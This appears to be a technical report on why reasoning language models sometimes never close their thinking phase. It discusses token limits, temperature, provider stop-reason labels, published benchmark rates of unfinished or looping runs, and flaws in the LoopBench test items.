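# Reasoning models that never reach a final answer: causes and consequences for evaluation

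## How a reasoning model ends its thinking, and what it means to end without an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made these models popular in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later. Reasoning models have since become a standard part of new releases, as Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026).

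On most requests, a reasoning model finishes its thinking and then gives an answer. On some, it keeps generating until it reaches the tester's token or time limit and returns an empty answer. This affects people who run benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) and programmers who pay for a model by the token. The model may have been stuck, it may have needed more tokens or time, or the test's settings may have cut it off too early, and the response often doesn't show which.

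An unfinished response is a run that ends without a final answer, for any reason. The completion rate is the share of runs that reach a final answer within the limit.

### Stopping is a prediction

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in the question and everything it has generated so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for programmers, describes an interface that can list the most probable tokens at each step alongside the token actually chosen, which may not be among them.

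A reasoning model's output has two parts, the thinking and the answer, separated by an end-of-thinking token. In the usual design, this token is an ordinary entry in the vocabulary, and no separate component decides whether the reasoning is good enough. The thinking phase ends when the sampling procedure picks the token, which it can do only if the network gives the token enough probability at that step.

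Some arithmetic makes this clearer. Write *h*ₜ for the probability of the end-of-thinking token at step *t*, given that the thinking phase is still open. The chance that it is still open after *n* tokens is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

If *h* stayed at 1 in 1,000 throughout, the thinking phase would last 1,000 tokens on average, and about 0.7% of runs would pass 5,000 tokens even if nothing had gone wrong. In a real model, *h* varies. It should be close to zero in the middle of a calculation and rise sharply once the text contains a result worth reporting. If it doesn't rise, the model can keep thinking without ever giving a final answer.

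The probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the output, according to Google's *Gemini API*. The procedure divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. If the end-of-thinking token has probability 0.4 and the word "Wait" has 0.6 at temperature 1, those become 0.31 and 0.69 at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, so in this example it never chooses the end-of-thinking token. If the text after "Wait" keeps leading back to the same choice with the same scores, the run never ends. Outside testers can't try this on the current Claude models, because Anthropic's interface returns an error for any temperature other than the default, according to the company's guide *Thinking*.

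Training sets these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. In the recipe that DeepSeek published with R1, as Raschka describes it, the problems come from mathematics and code, where a program can mark an answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The reward depends only on the final answer and its format, so the model learns when to stop indirectly, from the attempts that happened to reach a right answer. Distillation trains a smaller student model on text written by a larger teacher. The student learns to imitate the teacher's stopping points, whether or not they suit the student's abilities.

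Since nothing guarantees that a model will stop on its own, testers and companies set a token limit, the largest number of tokens a run may generate. Truncation means cutting off a response at that limit, regardless of content and sometimes mid-sentence. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* describes the limit as a hard cap on thinking and response text combined. A separate "effort" setting influences how much the model thinks but doesn't guarantee any particular length. Researchers sometimes use a forced stop before the limit, inserting the end-of-thinking token themselves so that the model must answer from the reasoning it has so far.

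### One problem, three runs

Anthropic illustrates thinking with the small problem of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method takes three lines. Dividing 1071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 147 is seven times 21, so the answer is 21. The three runs below are invented, and each has a limit of 300 tokens.

In the finished run the model goes through Euclid's method, generates the end-of-thinking token and states the answer, 95 tokens in all.

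In the slow run, the model uses a clumsier method. It lists the divisors of 462 and tries dividing 1071 by each, starting with the largest. It finds that 462, 231, 154, 77, 66 and 42 don't divide 1071. It then reaches the limit before trying 33, 22 and 21, the last of which is the answer.

In the looping run, the model finds 21 by Euclid's method within 70 tokens. It then checks that 21 × 22 = 462 and 21 × 51 = 1071, writes that it had better make sure, and repeats the same check until it reaches the limit. This is a loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same text or reasoning step and does not escape.

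| Run | Visible text | Stop reason | Output tokens billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | "The greatest common divisor is 21." | natural end | 95 |
| Slow | none | token limit | 300 |
| Looping | none | token limit | 300 |

A tester who can't see the reasoning can't tell a slow run from a looping one, because their recorded results are identical. The slow run was still working toward the answer when it hit the limit, while the looping run had the answer for most of its length but never gave it as a final answer. A larger limit would let the slow run finish, but it might only increase the cost of the looping run.

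The difference is obvious from the full text. But a single truncated run, even one that is looping, can't prove non-termination, meaning reasoning that would not end at any practical limit. The end-of-thinking token may keep a small probability at every repetition, so the model could still sample it at token 301 or token 30,000.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return

All three companies withhold the raw reasoning by default, charge for it, and count it against the same limit as the answer. Their labels for a cut-off response differ.

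OpenAI, in a guide that covers GPT-6.2 Astra, tells developers that such a response has the status "incomplete", with "max_output_tokens" as the reason. The same reason appears when the run fills the context window, which is all the text the model can hold at once. Either can happen before the model produces any visible text, and the developer still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI's sample code asks for a short script under a limit of 300 tokens and prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" whenever the text is empty, so it would treat the slow run and the looping run alike. According to a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API* (2026), the list of outputs then contains only items of type "reasoning" and no message.

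A reply from Claude is a list of blocks, with thinking before text. On the current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the thinking block is empty unless the developer asks for a summary, and no setting returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic says a different model writes the summary, so forty repetitions of one check could well be summarized in a single sentence. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the labels: "end_turn" for a natural finish, "max_tokens" for the token limit, and "model_context_window_exceeded" for a full context window, for which OpenAI has no separate label. A Claude run cut off while thinking, before it starts its answer, therefore has the stop reason "max_tokens" and no text block.

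Google has two interfaces. In one, the finish reason "STOP" marks a natural end or a stop sequence that the developer chose, and "MAX_TOKENS" marks truncation. The other, documented in *Gemini Interactions API*, gives a run that hits its limit the status "incomplete" and uses "failed" and "cancelled" for other problems. Both count thinking tokens separately from answer tokens, so a large thinking count beside an empty answer shows where the tokens went. Google provides summaries of the thinking on request but charges for the full thinking.

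The finish reason "MAX_TOKENS" does not show why a model ran out of tokens. Developers posted two examples on Google's forum, both from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad sent a prompt of 17,759 tokens and received no text, the reason "MAX_TOKENS" and a count of 65,535 thinking tokens. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a ten-token prompt with a limit of 100 tokens also produced no text and the reason "MAX_TOKENS", with 99 thinking tokens. The limit in the second case was plainly too low. The first case could be a loop or a real attempt at a hard problem, and the response gives no way to tell which. The reply on the forum was to set a lower thinking budget, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as only a soft limit.

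The labels themselves have sometimes been missing or wrong:

- JensRoland, in *Gemini 2.5 API bug*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no finish reason when it hit the limit while thinking; a reply in the thread indicates that Google has since fixed this.
- In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer received a cut-off GPT-5 response with the status "complete" and no reason given.
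- A normal finish doesn't guarantee an answer either. The developer behind *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts* got the finish reason "STOP" and thinking but no answer text, and Anthropic warns of empty replies, two or three tokens long, that still report "end_turn", typically after the model has used a tool.
- On OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, a run that hits the limit partway through its answer may come back with no text, according to a developer in *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*. Such a run has got past its thinking phase and still looks as if it hadn't.

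### Five causes of an empty answer

At least five different things leave the answer field of a results file empty, and they call for different remedies.

A **loop** is a failure of the model, at least under the settings in use. To show that one occurred, a tester needs the raw text, which is available from models with downloadable weights but mostly not from the commercial interfaces above. A token count exactly at the limit is consistent with a loop but far from proof of one.

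**Long but progressing reasoning** keeps adding something new, such as another case, a ruled-out candidate or a corrected mistake. If allowed to continue, it would reach an answer, though not necessarily a right one. An evaluator can check this by continuing the run, or repeating it with a larger limit, and seeing whether an answer appears. Telling progress from repetition takes some judgement, since a model may reword the same failed idea many times without repeating a sentence.

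A **limit set too low** is a fault of the test. The reasoning is of ordinary length for that model and that kind of problem, but the tester didn't leave enough room for it. Even easy problems can take hundreds of tokens. Google Cloud's sample runs on the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0 used 885, 886 and 908 thinking tokens, so a limit of 800 would have cut off all three before an answer. The post *Responses API* describes a small experiment that gave GPT-5.2-Codex the same prompt at two effort levels, with a limit of 400 tokens. Low reasoning effort produced no blanks in five tries, and high effort produced five in five. Five tries is very few, but the limit could explain the result without any looping. An identical token count across failed responses also suggests this cause. *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* describes how developers worked out their problem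 after noticing that every stalled response had stopped at exactly 2,048 tokens. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. The line between this cause and long reasoning isn't sharp, because it depends on what counts as a fair allowance for the problem.

A **time-out** limits how long a run can take. Whether a run reaches that limit depends on the hardware's speed and the server's load as well as on the model, so the same sequence of tokens can finish on one machine and fail on another. A time-out also tends to leave less information about the run. Anthropic separates stop reasons, which come with successful responses, from errors, which mean the request failed, and a tester's program that disconnects early may receive neither. Google's example of a cancelled run in the *Gemini Interactions API* shows a status but no token counts. A loop, a long calculation or just a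 slow server may cause a time-out.

An **answer the grader failed to read** means the model did finish. Benchmarks usually use a small program, an extractor, to find the answer in the model's text, for instance by looking for a number inside a box. If the model wrote "so the divisor is twenty-one" in plain prose, the extractor may find nothing and record a blank. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) lists the extractor among the first things to check when every reward in a training run is zero or when an evaluation won't reproduce. This is the easiest of the five to rule out if the tester kept the original response and not only the extracted answer, because the stop reason is normal and the text is there to read.

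## How often it happens: counts from benchmark logs

Published rates of unfinished responses range from about one in a thousand to three in four, depending on the model, the questions, the token limit and the sampling settings. Several testers kept too little of the output to tell whether the model was looping.

### A small model on competition mathematics

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) give one of the more detailed counts in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, on 200 problems sampled from the 1983 to 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The model had one try at each problem, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The researchers later reran the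 same problems and recorded the network's internal activity to see whether it could predict which runs would finish.

| | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 113 (56.5%) | 124 (62.0%) |
| Unfinished | 87 (43.5%) | 76 (38.0%) |
| Accuracy of finished runs | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of unfinished runs | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Mean length of finished runs | about 4,100 tokens | 4,889 tokens |

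The model also attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which came out after its training data ended. It reached a final answer on 11, all correct, and did not finish the other 19.

Most of the gap in accuracy comes from the scoring, because a run without a final answer will usually count as wrong. Oladri and colleagues instead treat the gap as a sign that the runs split into two kinds. Surprisingly, ten of the 87 unfinished runs in the first test were marked correct. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized some old answers. Or it may have solved the problem and written the answer in its reasoning without ever closing the thinking phase. Their extractor could have picked up such an answer because it looks first for a boxed one.

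They also argue that difficulty explains little. AIME problems generally get harder from 1 to 15, and the problem number accounts for less than 19% of the variance in whether a run finished. This figure understates the effect of difficulty, because a yes-or-no outcome rarely gives a high percentage on this measure. The model failed to finish 41 of 59 runs (69%) on problems 11 to 15, compared with about a third of runs on the other problems. The researchers acknowledge that the problem number is only a rough guide to difficulty.

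The rerun had 11 fewer unfinished runs. Oladri and colleagues attribute this to normal sampling variability with 200 problems, but the problems were the same both times and greedy decoding doesn't sample. Rounding in the hardware is a more likely cause. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this on the same 7B model, using greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. At the numerical precision that Oladri and colleagues used, the standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for accuracy on AIME 2024 and about 6,000 tokens for output length. The first run's 43.5% is therefore better read as around 40%.

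Both runs also went against the developer's advice. DeepSeek tells users of the R1 series to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, including for benchmarks, "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". In its own tests, DeepSeek allowed these models 32,768 tokens, more than three times the limit in these runs. Oladri and colleagues mention the temperature advice and leave a comparison at 0.6 for future work. Their rate describes this model under greedy decoding and a tight token limit, and it may be much lower in normal use.

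The unfinished runs used about 65% of the tokens, because each one ran to 10,000 tokens. The researchers estimate that stopping them at the start would cut computation by 43.5%, but this understates the reduction because 43.5% is the unfinished share of runs, not tokens.

### Would the unfinished runs have ended?

Oladri and colleagues describe the unfinished runs as "a qualitatively different failure mode that more compute cannot resolve". In their list of limitations, they say they can't rule out that some would have finished with many more tokens.

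A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how little the totals can settle. Suppose there is no stuck group at all, and every run has the same small chance *h* of ending its thinking at each token. The natural estimate of *h* is the number of finished runs divided by all the tokens generated:

*h* = 113 / (113 × 4,100 + 87 × 10,000) ≈ 0.000085, or about 1 in 11,800.

The share of runs still thinking after 10,000 tokens would then be

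(1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.43,

and the runs that did finish would have a mean length of

1/*h* − 10,000 × 0.43/0.57 ≈ 4,300 tokens.

In the first run, 43.5% were unfinished and the mean was about 4,100, so this crude model comes very close. For the rerun, it predicts 40% unfinished and a mean near 4,250, which is a looser fit to the observed 38% and 4,889 but still not far off.

The prediction could have failed. If the finished runs had averaged 1,000 tokens, the same method would have predicted that only 32% of runs would be unfinished, well below 43.5%. That gap would have been a reason to suspect two groups.

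The share and the mean therefore don't show that some runs would never finish. They don't rule it out either. A constant chance of stopping isn't realistic, and a mixture of runs that end at around 4,000 tokens and runs that never end could give the same totals. Three other kinds of evidence would help more:

- **The lengths of the finished runs.** A constant chance would put about 16 of them between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. A clean split into two groups would put hardly any there.
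- **A larger limit.** At 32,768 tokens, a constant chance would leave about 6% of runs unfinished. If the 87 runs were really stuck, the rate would stay near 43%.
- **The text.** The researchers describe the unfinished runs as loops but don't count how many repeated themselves.

The first of these only requires better records. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which models how runs end under a token limit, uses records of the limit, length and outcome of every response. With the 200 response lengths from this test, anyone could check in a few minutes whether they fall into two groups.

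### Loops in saved output

In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) saved the tokens from three models' responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that is mostly easier than AIME. Each model tried every problem 30 times, with its developer's recommended sampling settings and a limit of 65,536 tokens. Two were NVIDIA reasoning models, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Nemotron Super 49B v1.5. They gave 15,000 responses each and reached the limit in 9 and 16 of them, respectively, or about 1 in 1,200 overall. Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, reached the limit six times.

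Of these 31 responses, 25 ended in exact repetition, meaning that their last 4,096 tokens repeated a cycle of at most 2,048 tokens. In four cases the cycle was a single token. Loops do occur at recommended settings with a high token limit, but they were very rare here. The limit also prevented few correct answers, since even half of it, 32,768 tokens, would have cut off only seven correct responses from the two reasoning models.

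Nemotron Super also ended 13 responses without closing its thinking phase. The scorer didn't class these as truncated, so a count of truncated runs alone would miss them. Five of Llama's long responses repeated themselves and then ended normally, so even exact repetition doesn't prove that a response never ends.

The results exclude Llama-3.1-8B, the model that seemed to have the most trouble. It hit the limit in two of eight trial requests. In the main test it finished 4,354 responses within twelve minutes, then slowed to about 1.2 a minute. Chen stopped it after three hours because the rest would have taken several more days. He never inspected those responses, so the model's rate of looping is unknown. Testers who drop a model for being too slow may be excluding the one with the most unfinished runs.

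The gap between Chen's rate and the 43.5% on AIME has several possible causes, including easier questions, different models, random sampling and a limit more than six times as large, but these counts don't show which of them are responsible.

### Hidden reasoning and a low limit

In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found far higher rates in newer models. Their benchmark has 200 case descriptions from traditional Chinese medicine. In two separate tasks, a model picks one or more of ten options to identify each case's syndrome (the pattern of illness) and its pathogenesis (how the illness arose). With a plain prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave no readable answer on 61.5% of cases in the syndrome task and 67.0% in the pathogenesis task. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 37.5% and 49.0%. Kimi K3 and two Qwen3 models answered at least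 97% of the time.

Across all repetitions, the two DeepSeek models produced 942 unfinished runs, and 928 of them had no visible text. The other 14 contained sensible clinical analysis that broke off mid-sentence, with no sign of a loop. The testing program saved neither the reasoning nor the token counts, so nobody can check the 928 for loops. Liu and colleagues argue from timings and other indirect evidence that the models were failing to converge, not just running out of tokens.

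The argument the researchers consider strongest comes from an August test of V4-Flash, which used a longer, structured prompt, a limit of 16,384 tokens and a command, "/no_think", meant to turn reasoning off. Of the 102 cases with no readable answer, 92 took between 121 and 159 seconds, about long enough to use the whole limit. The other ten ended within 60 seconds with formatting errors. A complete answer needs well under 1,000 tokens, so the researchers conclude that a quarter of all cases can't have needed more than 16,000.

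There are two problems with this. In September, the same command made V4-Flash reason for longer, so reasoning may not have been off in August either. The empty stretch between 60 and 120 seconds also shows very little, because the 102 cases include only runs without a readable answer. A run that finished in 90 seconds with a readable answer wouldn't be among them.

They also point out that V4-Pro's answers are only about 100 characters long, yet 36.5% and 47.5% of its runs used all 8,192 tokens and returned no text. This establishes that the answer wasn't what used up the tokens, but a short answer can still need a lot of reasoning.

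In the syndrome task, the runs without text all took a similar time, between 67 and 113 seconds. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of exhaustion rather than productive long reasoning. However, any run that stops at 8,192 tokens takes roughly the time needed to generate that many, whether the model was looping or one line from finishing a calculation.

Two remarks elsewhere in the paper suggest different explanations for the two models' unfinished runs. The researchers say V4-Flash routinely writes more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If so, the 8,192-token limit was too low for it, which would explain many of its blanks. V4-Pro, however, needs only about 1,000 tokens of reasoning when it finishes. With 37.5% of runs unfinished at 8,192 tokens, the constant-chance calculation predicts a much higher average for finished runs, about 3,400. V4-Pro's runs therefore seem to divide into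 short ones and very long ones, although the figure of 1,000 is approximate and the long runs might still have ended eventually.

Liu and colleagues' structured prompt restored most of the answers, but in the main comparison it also had four times the token limit. To test the effect of the limit alone, they tried giving V4-Flash the same plain prompt with 32,768 tokens, but on September 19 the service began sending V4-Flash requests to a newer model, and they had to discard the results. They have a patent application pending on the method behind the structured prompt, which gives them an interest in explaining the blanks as a failure of discipline that a better prompt can fix. They have not released the prompt, which makes the claim harder for others to check.

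### Small Qwen models

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) compares a new coding model from the software company JetBrains with several others of similar size. Kojic and colleagues report that, with greedy decoding, the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never produced the end-of-thinking token on "a non-trivial fraction of prompts" and "continued to reason indefinitely", which in practice can only mean until the context window was full. This is the strongest wording in any of the reports, but they don't say how many prompts were affected or whether the text was repeating.

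They responded by forcing every thinking model to stop reasoning after 32,000 tokens. They call this limit generous but arbitrary, since Qwen publishes no recommended threshold for models of this size. In their experience, larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning from images, more than 15% of the responses from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B were truncated or overflowed the context window in most settings. The researchers left those results out of their rankings. They counted repetition, running out of tokens and time-outs all as truncation, so we can't tell from this figure how many responses were loops.

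A model that is nearly unusable on one benchmark without a cap can answer reliably on another. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave a readable answer in 99.5% of syndrome cases and all pathogenesis cases, with greedy decoding and only 8,192 tokens.

### Newer and larger models

Other tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how much its rate of missing answers can vary. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model returned nothing on 51.2% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at a limit of 16,000 tokens. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the figure was 36.1%.

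In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran seven reasoning models, including V4-Pro and V4-Flash, on five multiple-choice benchmarks at temperature 1. Of the 15,377 runs, 68 (0.4%) lacked a valid answer. Even if all 68 had come from V4-Pro, it would have failed to give a valid answer on only about 3% of its questions.

That low figure includes 408 repeat attempts with a limit of 64,000 tokens. At least 340 of them gave an answer, since only 68 runs in the whole set lack one. Wang and colleagues selected which runs to repeat, so the rate of missing answers on first attempts was probably higher. Each repeat was also a new sample, so it could have reached an answer because of the higher limit or by chance.

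Models can often fail to reach a final answer even when the questions aren't hard. *Same question, different history* (2026) asked models about disputed historical credit and compared their answers across languages. With reasoning on and a fixed output limit, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer only about 23% of the time. With reasoning off, that rose to about 95%, so the limit was long enough for the answers themselves.

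| Test | Model | Questions | Token limit | Unfinished or no readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Nemotron Nano and Super | MATH-500 | 65,536 | 0.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven models | Five multiple-choice sets | Up to 64,000 on repeats | 0.4% |
| Oladri and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 1983–2024 | 10,000 | 43.5%, then 38.0% |
| Oladri and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 10,000 | 63.3% |
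| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Diagnosis, two tasks | 8,192 | 37.5%, 49.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Diagnosis, two tasks | 8,192 | 61.5%, 67.0% |
| *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 16,000 | 51.2% |
| *Same question, different history* | GLM-5.1 | Historical credit | Fixed | About 77% |

The high rates in the table all come from tests with tight or fixed token limits, and the low rates come from tests with generous limits. This pattern is consistent with models running out of tokens, but the tests with generous limits also used easier or multiple-choice questions, so the table can't show how much of the difference the limit explains.

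A search in December 2026 found no completion rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. Testers could count truncated responses without seeing the reasoning, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google label responses that reach the token limit.

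## Controlled comparisons: which models, settings and tasks produce endless loops

The benchmark logs differ in model, questions, token limit and sampling settings, so their rates are hard to compare. Two larger studies ran many models on the same questions under the same settings and searched the text for repetition. Both found that most models loop more at low temperatures. Their results conflict on whether smaller and distilled models loop more.

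### Nine open models on 60 AIME problems

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tested nine reasoning models with downloadable weights on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A response counted as looping if some 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

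All nine models looped at low temperatures, and loops became rarer as the temperature rose. These are the rates with greedy decoding, along with the rates under a stricter rule of 60 appearances:

| Model | At least 20 appearances | At least 60 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
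| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

In the test by Oladri and colleagues, the 7B distilled Qwen left 19 of 30 AIME 2025 problems unfinished at 10,000 tokens. From that rate, the constant-chance calculation predicts that only about a quarter of all runs would still be going at 30,000 tokens. Pipis and colleagues found that 49% of all the same model's responses were looping under the larger limit, on a set that also includes AIME 2024. Many of the earlier unfinished runs were therefore probably loops that wouldn't have finished even with triple the limit.

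Within each family, larger models looped less. Among the distilled Qwen models, the share of responses that looped fell from 76% at 1.5B parameters to 37% at 32B. Of the two OpenThinker3 models, which were distilled from QwQ-32B, the smaller looped in 30% of responses and the larger in 10%, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B itself. Pipis and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the students learned their teacher's behavior imperfectly.

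However, the students are much smaller than their teacher, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Models of the same size also loop at very different rates. At 32B, the distilled Qwen looped in 37% of responses and QwQ in 4%. At 1.5B, the distilled Qwen looped in 76% and OpenThinker3 in 30%, although both are distilled. These gaps are about as large as the gap between the smallest and largest distilled Qwen, so training seems to matter roughly as much as size.

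Pipis and colleagues compared how a student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, and its teacher continued the same text. They took the student's response to an AIME 2025 problem, cut it just before its final loop, and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, while the teacher never looped and sometimes reached the correct answer. The experiment was small and covered only this one problem.

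The teacher's five continuations contained only two different texts. The 20 greedy responses to each AIME problem probably include many duplicates too, so the effective sample size for the rates in the table is closer to 60 problems than to 1,200 independent runs.

Reinforcement learning made little difference to looping in the one pair of models that allows a comparison. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a light round of reinforcement learning added, and the two looped at nearly the same rate.

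### Harder problems, with one exception

Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's own accuracy at temperature 0.8, which is a better measure of difficulty than the problem number that Oladri and colleagues used. They then compared greedy decoding on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% of responses to the easy ones. However, hard problems also need longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to loop even if the risk at each step is the same.

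The two Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." This happened more on easy problems because the models found the answer more often.

The effects of size and distillation also appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives independent support, using a different definition of looping. It measured the share of failed AIME 2025 responses that kept returning to a step the model had already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, this share was 83% for the 1.5B distilled Qwen, 52% for the 7B and 44% for the 14B. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable tokens, the shares fell to 48%, 38% and 28%.

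### A loop is not always an unfinished response

Pipis and colleagues report how many responses looped, not how many lacked an answer. These counts can differ because a model can repeat a sentence 20 times and then move on. The difference could be large for the 32B distilled Qwen, whose looping rate drops from 37% to 22% when the rule requires 60 appearances. Some of its loops either ended or began too late to reach 60 before the limit.

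*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both figures for an 8B and a 32B model compressed to two bits per weight, which damages a model badly.

| Model and temperature | Looped | Reached the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 32B, temperature 0 | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| 32B, temperature 0.6 | 18.0% | 13.2% |
| 8B, temperature 0 | 94.6% | 98.0% |
| 8B, temperature 0.6 | 90.2% | 93.4% |

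The two columns differ slightly. At temperature 0.6, at least 4.8% of the 32B model's responses looped but still ended before the limit, and at least 3.2% of the 8B model's responses reached the limit with no loop detected. Raising the temperature helped the 32B model noticeably but the 8B model very little.

### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a benchmark designed to provoke loops. It has 700 items written by GPT-5, 100 in each of seven task types. Three types require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places, using square roots, long division and Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, circles of truth-tellers and liars, paths through grids with blocked points, and puzzles about what logicians can deduce from each other. Every item includes an instruction to show every step.

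The researchers count two kinds of loop. A number loop is a block of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. A statement loop repeats one or more whole sentences. At temperature 0.6 for the open models and default settings for the commercial ones, the rates were:

| Group | Number loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open reasoning models | 9.1–29.9% | 4.3–44.9% | 15.4–62.0% |
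| 3 base models | 13.5–20.6% | 0.2–2.1% | 15.6–22.3% |
| 5 instruction-tuned models | 17.9–25.0% | 0–2.9% | 17.9–25.3% |
| 6 commercial models, thinking on | 4.4–18.6% | 0.3–4.9% | 4.7–23.4% |
| The same 6, thinking off | 6.7–19.4% | 0–1.4% | 6.7–20.8% |

Base models are trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models are also trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. Both produce number loops about as often as reasoning models do, but statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. The most direct evidence comes from the six commercial models, which were each run with thinking on and off. All six produced more statement loops with thinking on.

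Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest totals, around 5% with thinking on. These may be underestimates because Anthropic and Google withhold the raw reasoning, where a loop could go unseen. Both models are more than a year old.

More random sampling reduced looping in most of the open models. The 7B distilled Qwen looped on 92% of items at temperature 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1.0. Duan and colleagues also let the model choose among more candidate tokens at each higher temperature, so temperature alone may not explain the drop. Phi-4-reasoning was an exception, looping on 53%, 41% and 48% of items at the same three temperatures. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, its statement loops fell from 33% to 9%, while its number loops rose from 20% to 39%.

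### Why LoopBench produces so many loops

The same models rarely looped on ordinary benchmarks. At temperature 0.6, the 7B distilled Qwen looped on 62% of LoopBench and 6.7% of AIME 2025 (two of 30 problems). It looped on 7.5% of 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test covering many subjects. Several other models didn't loop on AIME at all. Duan and colleagues conclude that LoopBench exposes a weakness that standard tests miss.

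That may be true, but some of the items are flawed. The paper prints one example of each task type, and at least three of the seven have serious problems:

- **Square root.** The model must compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. Qwen models write each digit as a separate token, so a correct answer from one of them would count as a number loop. Duan and colleagues say that no item needs more than 500 digits, but this one does.
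- **Path planning.** The model must cross a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), changing one coordinate by 1 at each move. Every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is blocked, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes the sum by exactly 1, so any path has to pass through a point with sum 3. All of those are blocked, and no path exists.
- **Logicians.** Sixteen logicians stand in a four-by-four grid, each with a hidden number. They can see the other numbers in their row and know that every row adds up to 50. Each could therefore work out their own number immediately by subtraction, but the puzzle says that nobody knows theirs for 35 rounds.

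The Tower of Hanoi example does have a solution, but with 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. A description of the pattern is an acceptable answer, but the general instruction not to skip any steps pushes the model toward listing every move.

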